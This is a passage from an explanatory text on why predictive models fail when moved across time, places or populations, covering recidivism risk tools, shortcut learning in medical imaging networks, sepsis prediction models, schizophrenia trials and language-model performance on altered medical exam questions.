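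Lin and colleagues therefore ran four experiments with 645 participants, who gave 32,250 answers as probabilities. They randomly chose who would receive feedback. Two of the experiments used the Broward defendants, once for any rearrest and once for violent rearrest:

| Share of correct predictions | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
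| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces the original result. In the second, people did much worse than COMPAS, mainly because they overestimated the risk, even though the instructions repeatedly gave them the base rate. Feedback corrected much of this error. But COMPAS was only as accurate as a rule that predicts no one will be violent, so the second column is better evidence that people made mistakes than that the software predicts well.

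The other two experiments tested ranking, using the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a tool that scores ten areas of a person's life, such as work, friends and drug use. Some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests, and others also saw descriptions of the ten areas. The extra information hardly changed how well people ranked the defendants, but it improved the regression's rankings. In one dataset, of 1,954 people on probation, 9% returned to prison or jail. Participants who saw the fuller descriptions and got no feedback placed 58% of those who returned in the riskier half of their ranking, compared with the 50% expected from a random split. The LSI-R placed 74% in its riskier half, and the regression placed 80%. In a smaller dataset with a base rate of 29%, the figures were closer together, at 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression.

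Farid answered in *Scientific American* that judges and parole boards build up years of knowledge about the people before them, so participants who receive feedback may be a closer match for these officials than participants who don't. Neither study tested judges, so this remains open. Dressel added that accuracy of 65 to 70% is too low for decisions that can keep someone in jail for weeks, even if people do slightly worse.

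Bansak (2018) reanalysed the original answers in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that the crowd was poorly calibrated. He took the crowd's probability to be the share of the 20 participants who predicted reoffending, and this share was too often close to 0 or 1. Some of that overconfidence comes from the method, because if all 20 people think a defendant is 60% likely to reoffend, all 20 will answer yes and the share will be 100%. Still, courts mostly need probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, and the statistical models supplied better probabilities. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* similarly argues that valid assessments can correct the natural but mistaken belief that people who were recently violent will probably be violent again.

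### What age and a record explain

In the Broward data, age and criminal record predict rearrest within two years about as well as COMPAS does, so the other information COMPAS uses adds little to that forecast. This doesn't show that reoffending comes down to youth and a criminal record. Nor does the finding hold everywhere, since extra information did improve the regression's ranking in the LSI-R experiments.

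Even where age and criminal record are enough to predict arrests, they don't show what causes them. Arrests could fall with age because people find steady work, because they start families, or because the police pay less attention to older men. A long record could reflect a lasting inclination to offend, a heavily patrolled street, or the effects of earlier punishment that Prins found in Pittsburgh. Any of these causes could produce the same weights in a model.

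Woodward's test shows what the two-feature rule is missing. If a court erased a defendant's old convictions, the rule would immediately give a lower score, but the person would be the same, except perhaps for better chances of getting a job.

The participants presumably had some ideas about why people commit crimes, which neither the two-feature rule nor COMPAS has, but those ideas gave them no visible advantage. The short descriptions were a poor test of this because they left out almost everything that might explain a crime. The fuller LSI-R descriptions were a better test because they covered drinking, work and friends, and people still did no better with them. An untrained person's understanding of crime seems to add very little to this kind of forecast.

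A criminologist's understanding might not add much either. A new arrest can depend on events after the assessment, such as losing a job or meeting a police patrol. Someone who knew exactly how these events lead to crime and arrest would still not know which defendants would experience them.

Two methods with similar accuracy can also make different predictions about the same people. The crowd and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. Together with their accuracy rates, this implies that both were right about roughly 507 people and both wrong about 185. They gave opposite predictions for the other 308, so the forecast for nearly a third of defendants depended on which method the court used. Breiman had made a similar point about formulas that fit the same data equally well.

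### Children of the 1980s and the 1990s

All these comparisons used defendants from the same or nearby places and periods as the data used to build the models. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model predicts outcomes for people born a few years after those in the data used to build it.

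Montana and colleagues used a study that began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of Chicago children. Interviewers visited the families and recorded information about the children's personalities, homes and neighbourhoods, and researchers later added Illinois arrest records up to 2020. The analysis covered 1,057 people in two groups, an older one born between 1979 and 1988 and a younger one born in the mid-1990s. Montana and colleagues trained models on the older group to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. They applied the same models to the younger group, using information collected at roughly the same ages.

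One model used six kinds of information: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another used 35 features. Both were well calibrated for the older group. For the younger group, Montana and colleagues fitted a line to actual outcomes against predicted risk and found a slope of 0.53 for the smaller model, so young people with a predicted risk of 40% had an actual arrest rate of about 21%. The model overpredicted arrests in this group by 89%.

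The error appeared in every racial group:

| Arrests forecast for every 20 that occurred | Six kinds of information | 35 features |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 38 | 31 |
| White and other | 44 | 36 |
| Black | 33 | 29 |
| Latino | 41 | 32 |

A check for racial bias within a single generation would have missed this, because the models were well calibrated for each racial group in the older cohort.

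Someone checking only the AUC would also have missed most of the problem. The larger model's AUC fell just from 0.730 to 0.712 on the younger group, while its forecasts became 56% too high. The smaller model's AUC fell further, from 0.726 to 0.669.

Real tools rely heavily on criminal history and usually predict over shorter periods, so Montana and colleagues tested models closer to them. When they added arrests at ages 17 and 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the overprediction fell to about 67% for the smaller model and 35% for the larger one. Shortening the forecast to ages 22 to 24 gave similar results, as did restricting the test to people with very low self-control. But the study used a sample of the general population rather than defendants, and it tested models the researchers built themselves, so the size of the error for COMPAS or the PSA is unknown.

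Robert Sampson, one of the researchers, writes in Vital City that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and arrests for disorder by nearly 100%. Earlier work on the same people attributed the difference between the cohorts about equally to changes in crime and changes in policing. But the drop in drug arrests was not responsible for the overprediction, which hardly changed when Montana and colleagues left those arrests out.

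### What updating can and can't fix

If arrests had simply become rarer for everyone, developers could correct the forecasts by changing only the model's starting value, w₀. That value did change. A person whose other terms in the formula are all zero has a predicted risk of 32% in a model trained on the older group and 16% in one trained on the younger group.

But other weights changed too. Having a single caregiver had a weight of 0.16 in the older group and 0.68 in the younger. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with fewer arrests in the older group (−0.50) and more in the younger (+0.45). The weights for being male and for low self-control stayed almost the same. Which weights shift depends partly on the other variables in the model, so the individual figures don't mean much by themselves. Together they indicate concept shift that a new base rate can't explain.

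Rescaling the old forecasts would therefore lower their total but leave the ranking unchanged. Montana and colleagues identified the riskiest quarter of the younger group twice, once with models trained on the older group and once with models trained on the younger group itself. On average, only 53% of the people were the same. Estimates from the younger group are less precise, which may account for some of the disagreement. Even so, a county that corrected its forecasts the way Ohlin corrected the Illinois parole table would probably keep flagging many of the wrong people.

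Retraining can correct the weights, and Montana and colleagues recommend doing it often. In practice, ten or even fifteen years can pass between updates. New York City developed a tool in 2003 to predict missed hearings and used it unchanged until 2020. Even a newly trained model is somewhat out of date, because its developers have to wait for the outcomes. A model of arrests between the ages of 17 and 24 can be trained only on people who turned 17 at least seven years ago. Developers can give recent cases more weight, but the estimates then depend on fewer people and become noisier. Trends also may not continue. Many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed, and a model that projected further declines would now predict too few arrests.

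Montana and colleagues would also like models to include measures of the social forces that affect a whole generation. This option is the hardest and depends most on understanding. Everyone in a cohort grows up in the same decade, so two cohorts provide little more than two observations of how society affects arrests, however many people are in each. Modellers therefore need to know beforehand which forces matter. The researchers tried adding neighbourhood poverty, home ownership and similar census figures from three points in each childhood, but the overprediction remained.

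None of this shows that judges would do better without the models. A judge who learned the job in 1995 may also expect too much crime from people born that year and, unlike a model, can't be retrained on new data.

### Predictions from before the reform

The justice system sometimes changes the conditions that its own risk scores were trained on. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, note that within about five years legislators in all fifty states had altered their pretrial systems, often to keep fewer people in jail. Many places adopted risk scores as part of these reforms, but the scores were built from older records. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions" because they carry forward past conditions that the reforms were meant to end. If a court starts sending text reminders or helping people with transport, more defendants will come to their hearings, but a model trained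 on earlier cases will still predict the old rate of absence.

The PSA's large collection of past cases makes its estimates precise and less dependent on any one county's habits. But cases from before a reform can't reflect the reform's effects, so adding more of them wouldn't help.

Koepke and Robinson expect such models to overestimate risk. But the missing outcomes of detained people can make a model underestimate it. In the earlier example, a model trained on released defendants predicted that 20% would miss a hearing, while the true figure for the whole group was 32%. If reminders cut missed hearings by a quarter, the rate among those released falls to 15% as long as the judge continues to detain the same people, and the model's prediction is too high. If the judge also starts releasing everyone, the rate is 24%, and the prediction is too low. A county can't tell from the old records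 which error its model will make, so it needs to follow up its own defendants after the reform.

### People for whom nobody has tested the tool

A model can also be used on people unlike those it was built on without any change over time. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man in a Canadian federal prison, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess him, arguing that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The results could affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and escorted leave, as Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*.

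In *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. It had done so by continuing to use risk tools without finding out whether they were wrong about Indigenous people, and the prisoner didn't have to prove that they were. Putting the burden of proof on the service is sensible, since it holds the records and a prisoner has no means of running a validation study.

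Such a check on COMPAS in Broward County shows that 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with high scores did. ProPublica warned that officials might overlook the difference. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, which the county didn't use.

Testing a tool on smaller groups is difficult even for a willing agency. If the tool flags 50 people from one community and half of them reoffend, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 64%. Agencies can pool several years of records to get a more precise figure, but those records would then span the kind of changes over time that Montana and colleagues found.

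### Recent tests and a new system in Michigan

Some places check their tools locally. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) examined how the PSA performed in 4,570 cases from that South Dakota county, with separate analyses by race and by gender. A study like this tests the score on people from the court where it will be used, though its results will also become outdated.

Michigan has taken on a harder problem with less public evidence. Its corrections department, which holds about 32,000 people, planned to start testing a new way of assigning prisoners to security levels at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The levels affect how freely prisoners can move and which activities and courses they can join. Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation where Dressel was working by 2020, helped develop the system. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*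 (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the department expects predictions of future violence to become about 30% more accurate, but that it didn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at this figure.

The announcement gave no method, so it is unclear what the number means. It could mean that positive predictive value rose from 20% to 26%, or that wrong predictions fell from 10% to 7%. If only 7% of prisoners are violent in a given period, a rule that predicts no violence from anyone would also be wrong 7% of the time. The announcement also did not say what information the system uses or whether staff can overrule it.

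The department emphasises that the new system will use real-time data rather than information from scheduled reviews. This should help when a prisoner's behaviour has changed since the last review, but it won't correct outdated weights. Those were the problem in Chicago, where the models had comparable information about both generations and still forecast far too many arrests. Prison conditions have also been changing quickly, with assaults on staff across the United States rising 77% between 2019 and 2024, according to the state's figures.

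Security levels also affect the outcome the system is meant to predict. A prisoner under close supervision has fewer chances to attack anyone, so a clean record at Level V, the highest, doesn't show what the same person would do at Level II. Michigan says it will use the pilot to test how well the tool performs before deciding whether to extend it. To do that, the department will need to compare forecasts with later violence separately at each level, with particular attention to prisoners whom the new system moves to a different level.

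## Diagnostic models that fail in new hospitals

The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts that are easy to list and understand. A neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray may take in 50,000 pixels, and nobody tells it which ones matter. Training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the label, whether the pattern comes from the patient's lungs, the X-ray machine or the ward's routines.

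A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable connection to that outcome. Training does not distinguish shortcuts from symptoms. Models are usually tested on held-back cases from the same hospital, which usually contain the same shortcuts, so a model that relies on them does well.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already believed were cancerous. The marks were good evidence, because the doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show. But a network meant to help with diagnosis has to work on lesions that doctors haven't yet marked.

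### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what they believed was the first test of whether neural networks that read X-rays work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

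Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels also included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

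Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on new images. The AUCs were as follows:

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

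Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when tested separately. In about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC on the mixed images, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without it is from NIH, so a network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

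A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But most other regions of an NIH image were also enough on their own to identify its source.

To test whether the pneumonia networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the rate at each of the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network relied on a shortcut, because the researchers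 changed little besides how well the hospital predicted the disease.

Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

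Some misleading clues would work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH images labelled as collapsed lung show these tubes. A network that relies on tubes could pass an external validation and still miss patients in an emergency department who haven't been treated yet. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the records reflect the treatment as well as the disease.

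### Covid-19 and the markers on the X-ray

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers reported several networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. Many trained their networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned. Their first dataset took its positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and its negative images from the NIH. Their second dataset, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, took both kinds of image from the region of Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-back images from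 it but lost half their predictive performance on the Valencia images. Networks trained on the Valencia images also did well on their own dataset and poorly on the other.

Simpler models had the same problem. The gap in performance also remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Valencia patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19. This suggests that the gap did not arise only because X-rays chosen for publication show unusually clear signs of disease.

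They then edited the images, in one pair swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of Covid-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much.

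DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease, which goes slightly beyond what they measured. Half the performance disappeared on outside images, and some of the rest might have come from clues present in both datasets, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. They showed that networks can recognise these clues in new hospitals, but not how much the Covid-19 networks relied on them. Because a model may rely on such clues, successful external validation does not prove that it has learned the disease.

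More careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of Covid-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found these shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as differences in how patients were positioned.

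### Equal on held-back cases, different elsewhere

Zech's network could reach its highest AUC on the mixed images only by identifying the hospital. In other cases, a model could do equally well with or without a shortcut, and the training data don't determine which kind of model training produces.

Suppose x₁ is 1 if an X-ray shows a shadow on the lung, x₂ is 1 if it has a certain style of marker, and the two always agree in the training data. Three models with a starting value of −1 then give identical predictions for every training case:

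| Weight on shadow | Weight on marker | Risk with shadow and marker | Risk with shadow but no marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

A test on held-back cases can't distinguish these models, but they would give very different results at a hospital that doesn't use the marker. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-back cases. Which model it produces may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights.

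They tested this by training 50 networks to classify ordinary photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. Accuracy on photographs held back from training averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the normal photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

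D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test images. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration for each camera type in the training data but clearly different calibration for the new one.

Another experiment used the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors diagnose it from blood tests, which most patients routinely have in the morning. Patients who need closer monitoring have extra tests at other times, so the timing of a test partly reflects how worried the staff are. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models with similar performance, then shifted the recorded times and removed tests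 that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes made the predictions worse, but by different amounts for different models. Even for two models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, most of the decisions that changed were at different points in patients' records.

Because of underspecification, a good result in external validation applies to the particular model tested, and retraining with the same method and data could produce one that fails. Underspecification also means that a model may not need a shortcut to perform well. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without the time of day did as well on held-back cases as one trained with it.

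### Antibiotics in the first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) that its AUC in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than random scoring, to 0.83.

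*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the model's poor results, including the use of antibiotics as predictors. A doctor who suspects sepsis will usually order antibiotics quickly. If a model raises its score in response, the score partly reflects what the doctor already suspects.

Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics for 60 of them before the diagnosis is confirmed. A model that flags everyone with an antibiotic order would detect 60% of the cases before confirmation, but its alerts would give doctors no new information, and it would miss the 40 patients for whom a warning might have helped. The number of false alarms would also depend on how often each hospital prescribes antibiotics for other reasons.

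Like the surgical ink, the antibiotics reflect a doctor's judgement rather than the disease itself. Wong and colleagues don't measure how much the antibiotics contributed to the first version's failures. They also mention outcome labels that weren't based on clinical criteria, which would have made the model learn something other than what doctors call sepsis.

### The second version at four health systems

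Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it beforehand. To compare the sites, they chose the threshold at each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

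| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

With these thresholds, a score of 25 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. So even after local tuning, a hospital can't simply adopt the threshold that worked somewhere else.

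MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was much rarer there than in Oregon, so a flag was less likely to be correct. At every site, at least 74% of the flagged patients didn't develop sepsis.

The last row of the table matters as much as the AUC. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If we count them as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the analyzed cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

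Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that is present or developing when patients arrive than sepsis that begins during a hospital stay. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. Michigan and Oregon also treat more complex patients.

The second version did better than the first at every site and threshold. On the same visits, the first version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive values from 7% to 14%. The second version was both redesigned and tuned locally, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each change.

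The improvement doesn't seem to come from relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, any of which may mean the doctor suspects sepsis. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

The alerts may have influenced the labels. The study's definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order them. Some alerts may therefore have been counted as correct partly because of the treatment they prompted. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the second version went live, which suggests that any such effect was small. The study didn't test whether the model saved lives.

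### One model with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.62

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. The model ran silently, so its scores couldn't influence treatment. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.86 when calculated per hospitalisation and 0.62 per prediction.

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a single hospitalisation can have hundreds. To count by hospitalisation, the researchers reduced these to one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay.

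This method makes the model look better in two ways. It ignores false alarms more than eight hours before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had little time for their scores to rise by chance, because they stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

To count by prediction, Tuttle and colleagues checked the model every hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and recorded whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

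Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold for most of the first day, falls, and rises again shortly before sepsis begins on the fourth day. This is one success if we count by hospitalisation, but a few correct alerts and many false ones if we count each prediction separately. At a threshold of 25, there were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by hospitalisation and 24 when counted by prediction.

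The first figure, counted by hospitalisation, is closer to what a hospital needs to know to put high-risk patients on a watchlist, though the choice of scores still makes the model look better than it is. A nurse deciding whether to respond to the current alert needs the second figure. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting them for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance, because early false alarms had muted later alerts that would have been correct.

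The gap is sometimes smaller. In Wong's study, the AUC for predicting sepsis within 12 hours was between 0.75 and 0.85 when calculated per prediction. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, which removes any advantage a model gains from sepsis being most common soon after arrival.

### From Boston to Amsterdam and back

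Other sepsis models also lose accuracy when they move. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, studied a neural network that predicts septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. They used intensive-care records from Boston and Amsterdam:

| Training data | AUC in Boston | AUC in Amsterdam |
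|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Some of the decline probably came from differences in record-keeping. For example, a blood urea measurement was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data but 0.5% of the Boston data. A model trained on data from both hospitals worked better than one imported from the other hospital, but not as well as one trained locally.

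On a mixed test set from both hospitals, the jointly trained model had an AUC of 0.86, which Tan and colleagues describe as stable performance. But this is higher than its AUC at either hospital, the same pattern Zech and colleagues found with X-rays. About 8.8% of the hourly records from Boston were positive, compared with 0.55% from Amsterdam, so ranking the records by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.75. The AUC on the mixed set is therefore weak evidence that the model would work in a third hospital.

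A model's performance in a new hospital can fall well below the average across studies. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) combined 34 studies and found an average AUC of 0.913 (95% confidence interval 0.887 to 0.933). That interval describes the uncertainty about the average. For a comparable model in a new setting, they estimated a range of 0.660 to 0.983. A hospital choosing a model needs this wider range, but even that range comes from studies that often reused the same public datasets.

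### Schizophrenia trials that don't predict one another

Clinical trials measure patients in a standard way and follow a fixed treatment plan, so they might seem a better source of training data. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) described a test of predictive models using five trials of antipsychotic drugs with 1,511 patients in total. All five trials recorded the same 125 facts about each patient at the start, including symptoms, blood tests and vital signs. The models predicted whether a patient's symptom score would fall by at least 25% within four weeks.

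Chekroud and colleagues published the full study in 2024. Their models predicted outcomes well within the trial they were trained on but failed in the other trials, so standard measurements were evidently not enough to make the predictions accurate in new trials.

Later studies suggest that this failure isn't inevitable. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* found that models trained on 384 patients could predict outcomes for new patients when they used 33 informative inputs. When the researchers added many uninformative inputs, the models failed to generalise even with 1,414 training patients. Extra inputs make overfitting easier, so the 125 inputs in Chekroud's study may have contributed to the failure there, though the later result doesn't prove it.

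*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports models that did work, though modestly, across two groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. When the researchers trained models on one group and tested them on the other, predicted and actual symptom severity after three months had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5. Predictions of remission had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for people who do and don't reach remission) of about 64 to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with only eight or nine inputs still predicted better than chance.

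### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can correctly answer more than 90% of the multiple-choice medical exam questions in the MedQA collection. They may be reasoning about the patient, or they may have learned which answers tend to go with which descriptions. The second approach would be a shortcut if it failed on questions in an unfamiliar form.

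Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. All six models they tested scored lower on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. The other three fell by between 26 and 37 percentage points.

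Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. But the original question only requires recognising the best option, while the altered one requires being confident that every listed option is wrong. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, but the study didn't test them. The large differences between models are more informative, because they show that models with similar scores on the original questions can have very different abilities.

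Questions that require an image give a clearer sign of a shortcut. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 answered 66.3% of such questions correctly with the image and 37.7% without it. Guessing would give 20%, so the model must have used something in the text. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it often declined to answer, which is the better response.

All of these models are now old, and the tests on newer ones use different alterations. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four models on 100 MedQA questions. Shuffling the options made no detectable difference to three of them, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better, so the models weren't relying much on the position of the answer. GPT-5.5 still gave a confident answer 12% of the time when the correct option was missing and 17% of the time when necessary information about the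 case was missing.

*From Small to Large* (2026) removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and asked models to produce the answers. On MedQA, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 94.7% to 76.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 94.4% to 69.1%. Multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how often these models would reach the right answer unaided. But people also find it harder to recall an answer than to recognise one, so the decline doesn't show that the models depend on shortcuts.

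So the 2025 results may not hold for current models, and the 2026 results don't show that the weakness has gone. Giving Bedi's altered questions to both current models and practising doctors would help separate the effect of losing a shortcut from the effect of a harder question.

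## Whether an opaque model can capture or convey a mechanism

Exam scores can't settle whether a language model reasons about the patient, just as a high AUC couldn't settle whether an X-ray network had learned to recognise pneumonia. Looking inside the model might, but it helps to keep three questions apart:

- Do people understand the model, in the sense that they can follow how it gets from input to output?
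- Do they understand the world better by using it?
- Does the model itself represent the mechanism behind the outcome?

Whether people can understand a model is a separate question from whether it represents a mechanism. Anyone can follow a rule that predicts rearrest from age and past convictions, but the rule represents none of the causes of crime. A neural network could correctly represent how a disease progresses in a form that nobody has managed to interpret.

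### Coins, moles and missing evidence

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can understand the world through a model whose workings they can't follow. She thinks the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is meant to represent.

She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only a checkerboard and two kinds of coin. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. This continues until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when only 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The model shows how mild preferences could divide a city, but not that they did, and when Schelling introduced it nobody had evidence either way. Tests many years later gave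 limited support to the idea that such preferences contribute to segregation.

The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Understanding how a model works is different from understanding the world with it. A programmer could know every line of a Schelling simulation and nothing about cities.
2. People can learn from a model without knowing how it carries out its steps. Schelling's model gives the same lesson on a checkerboard and on a computer.
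3. Ignorance of a model does block understanding if people know only its inputs and outputs. But developers of neural networks know more than that. They choose the structure and the training method, and they can make maps of which parts of an image most influenced the result.
4. Some networks are equally opaque but give people very different amounts of understanding, and the difference matches the link uncertainty.
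5. So link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is what mainly limits understanding.

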